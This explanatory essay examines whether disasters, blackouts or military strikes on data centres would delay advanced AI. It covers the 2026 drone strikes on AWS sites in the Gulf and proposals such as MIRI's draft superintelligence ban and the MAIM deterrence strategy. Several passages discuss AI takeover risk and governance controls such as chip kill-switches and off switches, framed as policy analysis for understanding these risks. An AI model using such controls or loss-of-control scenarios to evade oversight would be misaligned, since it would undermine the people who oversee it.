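Epoch AI argues that the current growth can't continue for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. If growth slows before the disaster, T gets longer and the same damage causes a longer delay. For example, if the stock were doubling every 18 months, losing 90% of both chips and production would cause a delay of five years instead of two and a half. Someone who expects slow AI progress should therefore expect a disaster to cause a longer delay, but also has less reason to want a delay.

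### What survives

Model weights would survive wherever someone had a copy, and people all over the world could have copies of near-frontier models, since many are public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best private ones since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities was larger, at 6 to 7 months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's collection.

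Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a disaster would do more to stop people from training new models than from using existing ones. Even a small number of surviving chips could keep some of today's AI running.

Published methods would survive too, and so would most people who understand them, unless the disaster caused mass deaths. Knowledge of how to make advanced chips is more fragile because much of it comes from experience in a particular factory rather than from papers. If a factory's workers died or scattered, a company might rebuild the factory but struggle to run it. This is another reason regrowth after a collapse could be much slower than assumed in the model.

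### Better methods could shorten the delay

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. If they kept doing this after a disaster, AI could recover before the stock of chips did.

It is hard to say how fast this happens. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and they don't measure how much computing a developer needs for training.

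Another comparison suggests much slower progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from better-designed chips rather than better algorithms.

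Neither figure can go straight into the model, but it is easy to see how much the answer depends on the rate. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every A months, and researchers keep up this pace after the disaster. If production falls by the same share as the stock, the lag in what AI can do becomes

log₂( 1 / (1 − f) ) / (1/T + 1/A).

For a 90% loss, the delay is 22 months if A is two years, 17 months if A is one year and about 9 months if A is four months. All of these are shorter than the 30 months the hardware would take to catch up.

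Research would probably slow down, though, because it also needs chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), one leading developer seems to have used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Researchers also increasingly rely on AI to write their code. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If nearly all new methods depended on having plenty of chips, the lag could be close to 30 months after all. With chips scarce, researchers would at least have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer of them.

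### Would the delay make AI safer?

A delay of a year or two could be valuable to someone who expects superintelligence soon. If superintelligence were five years away, a 30-month delay would add 50% to the time researchers have to work on alignment and governments have to agree on rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that developers in a race give up some safety for speed, and that rapid development leaves society little time to adapt. Laws and treaties don't need AI chips, so in principle governments could make progress on them while the factories recovered.

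But 30 months is far less than some of the people most worried about AI want. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI call for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. They think that learning to resume safely might take decades of dedicated research. On the model above, a disaster could delay AI by decades only by causing a general collapse, which would probably prevent that research too.

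A delay helps only if it slows progress in AI capabilities more than it slows safety research. If safety researchers worked at half their normal pace during a 30-month delay, they would gain the equivalent of 15 months of normal work, and if the disaster stopped their work completely, they would gain nothing.

There are two reasons to think that slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set them out on behalf of people who favour racing, although they reject racing themselves. The first is that researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. The second is that powerful AI may be able to do safety research itself, and some companies' plans rely on this.

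This objection is weaker for the early months of a delay. Researchers would still have the models built before the disaster, which they understand poorly. They could study these models for years and still have more to learn, and some of that work needs few chips. The objection is stronger if the important problems appear only in models more powerful than any that survived.

Safety researchers might also have less time than the length of the delay suggests. If the factories survived a 90% loss, the stock of chips would grow tenfold in about eight months instead of the usual 30. Developers would at first only repeat earlier work, but any better methods found in the meantime would let them do more with the same number of chips. They might therefore reach new capabilities while everyone was still busy with the recovery.

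### Who would rebuild, and why

Barnett and Scher want a halt that lasts until researchers have good reason to believe that AI development is safe to resume, whereas a delay caused by a disaster would end when the factories were working again. They also want governments to build an "Off Switch" first, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to monitor and stop AI development. A disaster would provide none of these and could destroy some that already exist.

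Such controls might be easier to create after a disaster, because there would be fewer chips to track. Governments could perhaps require every new data centre to accept inspectors from the start. But they would have to agree quickly, at a time when many countries would be short of food and electricity and might be blaming each other for the disaster.

Countries might race to develop AI instead of holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to show how supporters of racing see the choice facing two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these scores, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

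Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture is wrong, because racing creates risks for the winner too. But how governments act after a disaster would depend on what they believe. The disaster would almost certainly hurt some countries more than others. A government that had been behind might see its best chance to take the lead, and one that had been ahead might fear that it was about to lose it.

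Countries would also find it harder to monitor each other's work. Barnett and Scher note that advanced AI projects are probably quite visible today, since they need many thousands of advanced chips. If better methods let a country do the same work with fewer chips, it could more easily rebuild in secret. A government that couldn't see its rivals' progress might assume they were ahead and cut back on safety testing to save time.

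The developers who recovered first might be more careful than today's leaders, but there is little reason to expect it. Who recovered first would depend largely on luck, such as which countries still had power, and otherwise on priorities. A government willing to give scarce electricity to data centres before restoring its hospitals would recover sooner, but it seems unlikely to develop superintelligence carefully.

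### Would a nuclear war or a general collapse help?

People who discuss the long-term future have considered whether a nuclear war could make AI safer by delaying it for decades or longer. The more hopeful among them think that survivors would take the dangers of technology more seriously after a catastrophe that technology caused. Power might also pass to countries that stayed out of the war, and those countries might be more cautious.

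But survivors might well learn a narrower lesson, and could spend the next century worrying about nuclear weapons while paying little attention to AI, which had never harmed them on that scale. A country that stayed out of a war because it was far away or had nothing worth attacking would not necessarily handle AI better. Some people fear that few open societies would survive, and that military governments competing for weapons would replace them. Such governments would have strong reasons to build powerful AI as soon as they could, and their citizens would have little say.

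People also disagree about how long the delay would last. If whole regions survived the war with their libraries, engineers and tools, they might rebuild much sooner than someone hoping for a long delay would expect. If hardly anything survived, rebuilding might take centuries, and people would then eventually face the same decision about AI, perhaps after losing most of what researchers now know about making it safe.

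## What a long power failure does to people

A blackout that shut down data centres would also cut power to the homes, hospitals and waterworks around them. People begin to die within hours of a large power failure, and researchers have estimated the death tolls of several recent ones. The longest of these affected an island of about 3.4 million people, who received outside help. Nobody has measured the effects of a year without power on a large country.

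### From hours to weeks

Medical equipment is among the first things to fail. In 7.6% of New York City households, someone uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, and the batteries in a home ventilator or oxygen machine usually last hours rather than days. Most gas boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls, so homes lose heating as well as air conditioning. People then light candles or run generators and grills indoors, and some die in fires or from carbon monoxide.

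A power failure can cut off water in tall buildings immediately. The New York blackout of August 2003 stopped lifts and the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Lower down, taps keep running until storage tanks empty and waterworks use up their backup fuel, which may take a few days. Toilets then stop flushing, and sewage works without power may release untreated waste into rivers. In Texas in February 2021, almost half the people on the state's main grid lost water, according to a survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021), although frozen pipes caused part of this.

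After a week or two, the main worries are fuel and food. Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, and lorries need fuel to deliver food. Card payments stop when phone and data links do, so people may be unable to spend money they have in the bank. After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, people queued for hours in the heat for supplies, according to *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Maternal Health*. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again after a month. Dialysis centres ran short of generator fuel and clean water, and some brought in generators and water filters from the US mainland, which could not provide that help if the whole United States had lost power.

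A solar storm could also interrupt satellite navigation and high-frequency radio, which people might turn to when phones fail. The radio blackouts can last about an hour, or several days near the poles, according to *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021).

### Deaths in past blackouts

Official death tolls often miss most of the people who die because of a blackout. The Texas health department counted a death only if a medical certifier verified its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). A coroner might record a heart attack without knowing that the person's oxygen machine had stopped. Researchers therefore often estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect for that place and time of year.

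Some of the clearest evidence on the effects of losing power comes from New York's two-day blackout in 2003. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) used death records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would normally have died on those days, allowing for the weather and the season. It found that accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total. The death rate stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout had not merely hastened deaths that would have happened a few days later. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists the causes Anderson and Bell suggested, including the strain of climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

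The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours, in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300. It found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Officials had reported only eight deaths in the two countries, half of them from fires or carbon monoxide.

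Even the Spanish excess may be partly chance. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's own monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths, with an interval from −35 to 330. Of 162 days in the same weeks of five other years, 11 began a three-day period with a larger excess. A ten-hour blackout in good weather evidently causes too few deaths to detect easily in mortality statistics.

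When the power failed in Texas during a severe freeze, people who lost it went without for 42 hours on average. The state's final count was 246 deaths (Svitek, 2022). These included 161 from hypothermia, 25 from existing illnesses that got worse (for example, when dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped), and 19 from carbon monoxide (Insurance Journal, 2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who advised on that analysis, later put the total at 814 but called this figure "very, very preliminary" (Texas Standard).

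In HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), Karlinsky says he thinks most of these people died because of the power failure and not the storm itself. His main evidence is that BuzzFeed News found no spike in deaths in neighbouring states, which had the storm but no widespread outages. This is good evidence that far fewer people would have died with the power on. But we can't divide the toll neatly between the cold and the power failure, because someone who freezes in an unheated flat dies from both, and the same blackout in May would probably have killed far fewer people. Only some of the deaths, such as most of the 31 from road accidents and falls, were clearly due to the weather alone.

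Nursing homes help to separate the effects of a power failure from those of the storm itself, because some homes lose power and others nearby don't. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, deaths within a week were about 25% higher in homes that lost power, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in Texas in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, and found significantly more deaths in homes that lost both power and water, but not in homes that lost only power. Their main comparison left out the week of the storm and the week after, so it would have missed people who died quickly.

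Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria in 2017 was much longer. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 households, which had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water by the end of the year. The survey implied 4,645 excess deaths, but it recorded only 38 deaths after the hurricane, so the confidence interval is wide, from 793 to 8,498. A study for the Puerto Rican government estimated the toll at 2,975. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the hurricane than in the same months a year earlier. That count is probably too low, because it doesn't account for the many people who had left the island.

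The surveyed households blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or prevented medical care, and nearly a tenth directly on the hurricane. Power cuts caused some of the delays, but so did blocked roads and damaged clinics. Kishore and colleagues also found that remote places went longest without power but did not have a clearly higher death rate. With so few deaths in the sample, this is weak evidence that the length of the blackout mattered little. Nobody has reliably worked out how many of the deaths after Maria the loss of power alone caused.

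| Blackout | Time without power | Excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | about 10 hours | 147 to 167 | 3 to 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | one to two days | about 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours on average | 702 to 814 | 24 to 28 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average | 1,650 to 4,645 | 490 to 1,370 |

### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

Campaigners for a stronger grid often warn of much worse. An opinion piece on Fox News says that a storm like the one in 1859 could cause blackouts lasting months or years, with "untold loss of life". The best-known claim is that up to 90% of Americans would die if the whole country lost power for a year. This figure goes back to a conversation about a novel, though people usually attribute it to the EMP Commission, a panel that Congress created to assess the threat from electromagnetic pulses.

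At a hearing of the House Armed Services Committee in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then-unpublished thriller by William Forstchen in which a nuclear pulse shuts down the United States and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham thought it was in the right range. He suggested the country could support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population at the time, as a mainly rural economy, but acknowledged that nobody had any experience of such a loss.

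In 2017 Graham and Peter Pry, the commission's former chief of staff, repeated the figure in written testimony to Congress, citing the commission's earlier testimony as support.

The 90% figure therefore comes from a rough comparison with the past, not from a model. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more, and modern farmers have better seeds and more cleared land. Graham's comparison also leaves out stored food, help from abroad and any repairs during the year.

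American farmers harvest at least 350 million tonnes of maize in a typical year, most of which goes to animals, fuel and exports. A person could get enough calories from about 0.7 kg of maize a day, so 340 million people would need roughly 87 million tonnes a year. There would therefore be enough maize to feed everyone, though poorly, at least until stocks ran out. Moving it from Midwestern farms to coastal cities without diesel would be harder, and people would need safe water long before they starved.

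The death rate in Puerto Rico was about 0.05 to 0.14%, so the 90% claim is more than 600 times higher than any death rate in the table. Puerto Rico is a poor guide to a national blackout, because ships and aircraft kept bringing supplies. Deaths could rise steeply once food and water ran out. But the evidence gives no reason to choose an estimate of 90% over, say, 10%, which would still mean 34 million deaths.

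### Feeding people without industry

David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has studied with colleagues how people could eat if electricity and industry failed worldwide. Modern farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, so harvests would shrink even if the weather stayed normal.

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Moersdorf, Rivers, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much crop yields would fall if farms lost their industrial supplies. They trained a statistical model on how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with the use of these supplies, then used it to predict yields without them. Predicted yields fell by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, while farmers still had stocks to ration, and by 35 to 48% once the stocks were gone. Some parts of Europe and the Americas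 could lose up to 75% because their farms rely most on industry, while most African countries would lose much less.

These losses would be terrible but fall far short of 90%. People could also eat much of the large share of crops that now goes to animal feed and fuel. Denkenberger and his colleagues have proposed other measures, such as planting more land, growing more beans and other crops that add nitrogen to the soil, and running vehicles on gas from wood. They argue that the world could feed nearly everyone this way if it prepared.

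Their work shows that the loss of industry need not cause mass starvation, but it can't show that governments would manage to prevent it. Governments would have to persuade farmers to give up grain, and countries to keep exporting it, when telephones and banks might not work, and very few places have planned for this.

### Hospitals, banks and public records

Losing data centres would do harm even where the electricity stayed on, because they serve far more than AI. Hospitals use them for patient records and test results, emergency services for handling calls, and banks for payments.

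On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire and the emergency shutdown stopped 647 government systems. People could not use postal banking or some official identity documents on their phones, and the emergency services lost some of their functions. The fire destroyed 96 systems and about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no backup elsewhere. Restoring all the services took months, even though the rest of the country still had power, working phones and engineers who could travel to the site.

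The 2025 blackout in Spain interrupted the system that researchers use to monitor deaths. Civil registries couldn't submit new records for several days, according to García-García and colleagues. The records arrived later, so the delay didn't affect the final count, but in a longer blackout a government might not know where people were dying.

A power failure can cut off both AI systems and hospital records, even if companies keep them in separate buildings. Many of the largest AI data centres do mostly AI work, but cloud companies also rent computers in shared data centres to AI developers, banks and health services, so damage to those buildings alone could affect all three.

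### The price of a delay

Oughton and colleagues estimate that a storm expected once in 250 years would cut power to between 5 and 6 million Americans by overheating transformers. If the power stayed off for three months, and people died at the rate implied by the Puerto Rican government's toll of 2,975 for Hurricane Maria, the storm would kill about 5,000 people. Nearly all the world's data centres would still have electricity, so AI development would hardly slow down.

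Suppose instead that the whole United States lost power for three months. At the same rate, about 300,000 people would die. Even if every AI chip in the world were in the United States and none had backup power, AI developers would lose only three months of computing, so there would be 100,000 deaths for each month of delay. The real ratio could well be worse, because many AI chips are in other countries, most of the factories that make them are in Asia, and Americans could not count on the outside help that Puerto Rico received.

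On the simple model of chip growth, delaying advanced AI by decades would require a general collapse of industry. If the collapse killed even one person in twenty worldwide, 400 million people would die. In principle, an attack aimed only at AI chips and the factories that make them could delay advanced AI with far fewer deaths.

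## States that would strike data centres

Governments have the military means to attack AI chips and the factories that make them, and two serious proposals would have governments destroy computing facilities in some circumstances. In one, countries agree to ban superintelligence and enforce the ban, using force if nothing else works. In the other, rival powers deter each other without a ban, by threatening to sabotage any project that might let one of them dominate the rest. Nobody has tried either. The closest thing to a test is Iran's attack on commercial data centres in 2026, in a war that was not about superintelligence.

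### What happened in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, drone strikes damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. Drones hit two of them directly, in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

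AWS groups its data centres into zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, so that a region can keep running if any one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. The third kept running, though *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that some of its services were indirectly affected. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted their power, and in some places water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage.

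About a dozen core AWS services failed or faltered, including rented computers, file storage and databases. Three large Emirati banks reported disruptions, as did two payment companies and Careem, a ride and delivery app used in the Gulf.

Repairs were first expected to take at least a day, according to SunStar's *Amazon cloud hubs in UAE damaged in drone strikes* (2026), but AWS soon warned of a "prolonged" recovery. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region became unavailable, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026)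 describes the loss of some customers' data as permanent.

In March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the April failure. AWS told AFP that most customers in the UAE had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). A bank, for example, could therefore restore its services while the data centre it had rented stayed shut.

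An AI developer with copies of its model weights could also move to another site, if it could find enough chips in one place. The failures in the Gulf were in banking, payments and storage, so they are weak evidence about how long the loss of a large training site would delay a developer. If the site held 5% of all AI chips, the simple model of chip growth implies that the world's factories could replace those chips in about 19 days. The developer would probably need much longer, because it would have to outbid other buyers and build or rent somewhere to put the chips.

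### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

The proposal to enforce a ban with airstrikes reached a wide audience in March 2023, when TIME published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called on governments to shut down every large GPU cluster and every large training run, with no exceptions for their own militaries. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, track every GPU sold, and sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

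The essay became notorious for its proposal that governments "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky wrote that they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to make large training runs less likely. He ranked the dangers this way because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

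Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than a nuclear war that his own policy was likely to cause. The headline is fairly close to his view, since he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But it omits his premise that the AI would kill everyone, and he proposed risking a nuclear war, not starting one.

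Some readers also objected on grounds of consent. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader defended the essay as a call for treaties "with teeth". A second replied that the essay went considerably further, because it proposed attacks on countries whether or not they had signed anything. A commenter on LessWrong's copy called the policy "GPU imperialism".

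The critics read the essay correctly on this point. A defender can reply that people in the member countries would also die if a country outside the agreement built a lethal AI, so they don't need that country's permission to protect themselves. That reply works only if the attackers are right about the danger. The country under attack might sincerely believe its project was safe, and it would have had no say in the decision to treat the project as dangerous.

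Yudkowsky answered his critics in two notes added to the essay at the end of March 2023. In the first, he argued that all laws and treaties rest on force, and that a writer who proposes one should say so. He thought critics could fairly argue that the treaty was not worth the consequences, but that it was dishonest to describe a call for a treaty as a call for lawless violence. In the second, he denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that governments should be ready to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. The second note corrects a common misreading, but it also confirms that a country could become a target without joining the agreement.

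### What the argument for a strike depends on

Another commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought that judgement of the proposal depends entirely on the probability of disaster, and that nearly everyone would call it deranged at around 1% and support it above 50%.

Two other probabilities matter as well. Let p be the chance that AI wipes out humanity if nobody strikes, s the share of that chance that the strike removes, and q the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. If the two disasters were equally bad, the strike would make the world safer only if

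p × s > q.

Suppose advanced AI has a 50% chance of causing human extinction, and destroying one data centre among many would remove 2% of that danger. The strike would then lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If nuclear war is counted as equally bad, the strike makes things worse when it has more than a 1% chance of starting one. Yudkowsky would accept a higher chance of nuclear war because he considers extinction much worse, but the share of the danger removed still matters a great deal. A strike could remove a large share only if it persuaded other governments and companies to stop developing advanced AI too, or if it enforced a ban that already covered nearly everyone else.

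### A draft ban and how it would enforce itself

In November 2025 MIRI published a full draft of such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, one five-hundredth of the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more total computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let people get around a limit on computing power.

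Under the draft, force comes late in the procedure. A country that suspects another of cheating sends it a question, which the suspected country must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

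Article XII allows a member country to take these actions against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if credible evidence shows that the target is building superintelligence or is about to start. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the country must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives it wide discretion. The other members promise not to retaliate.

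This answers some of the criticism of Yudkowsky's essay, which gave no procedure, but not the complaint about consent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and says members must treat it accordingly. A member can't fully leave the treaty either. It must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence.

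The weakest part of the draft is its check on members that attack. A member can act before the council rules, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards, when it can condemn a mistake but can't undo it. *Article XII*, a September 2025 version from If Anyone Builds It, at least required the council to report its review to a conference of all the members, but the November text dropped that requirement.

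The council also acts by unanimous consensus, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, and starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The procedure might restrain a small country, but if one of the two leading powers cheated, the other's last resort would be to attack a nuclear-armed country.

Some of the pressure to attack quickly may be unnecessary. By the earlier training-run arithmetic, 100,000 H100s in one place could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, long before the 36-hour deadline for a first reply. But the same chips would need nearly five months to match the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Unless someone had found a much better method, a country that broke the limit would still be far from superintelligence, and the coalition would have time to send inspectors. Scher and colleagues hope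 members will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a country from acting when it thinks its safety requires it.

Article XII of the draft is based on precedents, mainly the efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The precedents show that governments will use force against a technology they fear, but not that a strike resolves the dispute, since the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again eight months later. North Korea is a worse precedent for the draft because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

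Governments could also arrange in advance to disable chips without attacking anyone. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to shut down the chips permanently. They also suggest making chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. They left these stronger measures out of the draft to keep its demands modest. If engineers could make the switches secure, governments could stop a rogue data centre without an explosion or a blackout. But the switches would have to be installed before a crisis, and a country that refused to join would not accept them.

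### Deterrence without a ban

A ban needs countries to cooperate before they can enforce it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that rival states can hold each other back without a ban. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

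A government that learns a rival is close to building superintelligence has reason to fear two outcomes. The rival might keep control of the AI and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of an AI that then threatens everyone. The government will therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rival knows this, so it has less reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to work in both directions, so that no great power can safely race for a monopoly.

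They describe a ladder of responses that starts with espionage to learn what a rival is doing, then rises through covert sabotage, cyberattacks that the victim would notice, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, because a government could do enough damage lower on the ladder. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

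Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the great powers' current position, not as a call to attack anybody. But a threat deters only if the government making it is ready to carry it out, so a government that wants to preserve MAIM has to prepare for sabotage. The Center for AI Safety also promotes the paper by demanding that policymakers "put this strategy into action", which goes beyond description.

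The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, while MAIM threatens a country over what its AI project might become, before it has attacked anyone. A government that sabotages a project too early starts a needless conflict, but if it waits too long, its rival may already have a superintelligence.

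### Would the threat hold?

To avoid sabotage, a country has to know what would provoke it. Hendrycks and colleagues' trigger is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but companies improve AI gradually, and no single step reveals such a bid the way a test explosion reveals a nuclear weapon. The same data centre may answer customers' questions by day and train a more powerful model at night. A government could cross its rival's threshold without knowing it, or approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

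Governments could reduce this problem by publicly setting a threshold, as the draft ban does at 10^24 operations. Rivals might even agree on one while distrusting each other about everything else. But they would then need a way to check that nobody had crossed it, and deterrence would begin to resemble the kind of agreement it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement can last, because it is stable only while governments can closely monitor each other's projects and disrupt them. They think governments can probably do both today. They add that an AI company's security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but poor enough to let a rival government watch the project and sabotage it. No company would choose that level of security, and any government that feared sabotage would try to improve it.

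Better algorithms would make projects harder to detect because they would need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. The most advanced project might still be huge and easy to find, but a country willing to stay a few years behind could work almost unseen. If someone then discovered a much more efficient method, that country might catch up before its rivals noticed.

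Threatened governments can also spread their computers out or bury them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a very large data centre would take years longer and cost far more, which would give rivals time to respond. The Gulf strikes suggest that governments will at least consider dispersal and burial. According to The Times of Israel, Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE was revising its plans for a huge AI data-centre project and considering smaller, scattered sites and underground or blast-resistant buildings. If the threat of attack leads countries to hide and protect their computers, the threat will gradually become less credible.

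The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war. Even if covert sabotage killed nobody, the victim might discover it, blame the wrong party, or mistake it for the start of a larger attack. It might then respond with any weapons it had, especially if it believed that its rival was about to gain a permanent lead. The conflict would not necessarily become nuclear. Russia has endured repeated attacks on its territory in its war with Ukraine without using nuclear weapons. A government that had lost its leading AI project might also settle for sabotaging its rival's, which would leave the two roughly level. But there is no precedent for how a nuclear power would react to an attack on technology it expected to determine the balance of power this century.

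Barnett and Scher rated the danger of four possible futures. The table gives their ratings for two of the risks.

| Future | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low |
| The United States races for unilateral control | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | High |

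These are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt and who list difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks. Even so, the table gives reasonable arguments for and against MAIM. Mutual threats might slow AI and give people more time to learn to control it, but they do this by making war more likely. The researchers rate MAIM better than an American race for control, but not better than a halt that countries had agreed on.

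Supporters of MAIM can answer that governments can't simply pick the arrangement they prefer. If a great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence anyway, it is safer for everyone to know this in advance, so that nobody blunders into a conflict. This is the best argument for discussing MAIM openly, but a weaker one for relying on it. MIRI also expects frightened governments to attack each other, but draws the opposite lesson. Its summary of the draft ban presents inspections and a dispute procedure as ways to give those governments alternatives to attacking.

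### What the law allows

The UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" between states. Carayannis and Draper note two exceptions, for measures that the Security Council endorses and for self-defence. An airstrike on another country's data centre is plainly a use of force, and a cyberattack that wrecks machinery probably is too, but spying alone is not. Because the Charter also prohibits threats, even a public promise to bomb a rival's data centres could violate it.

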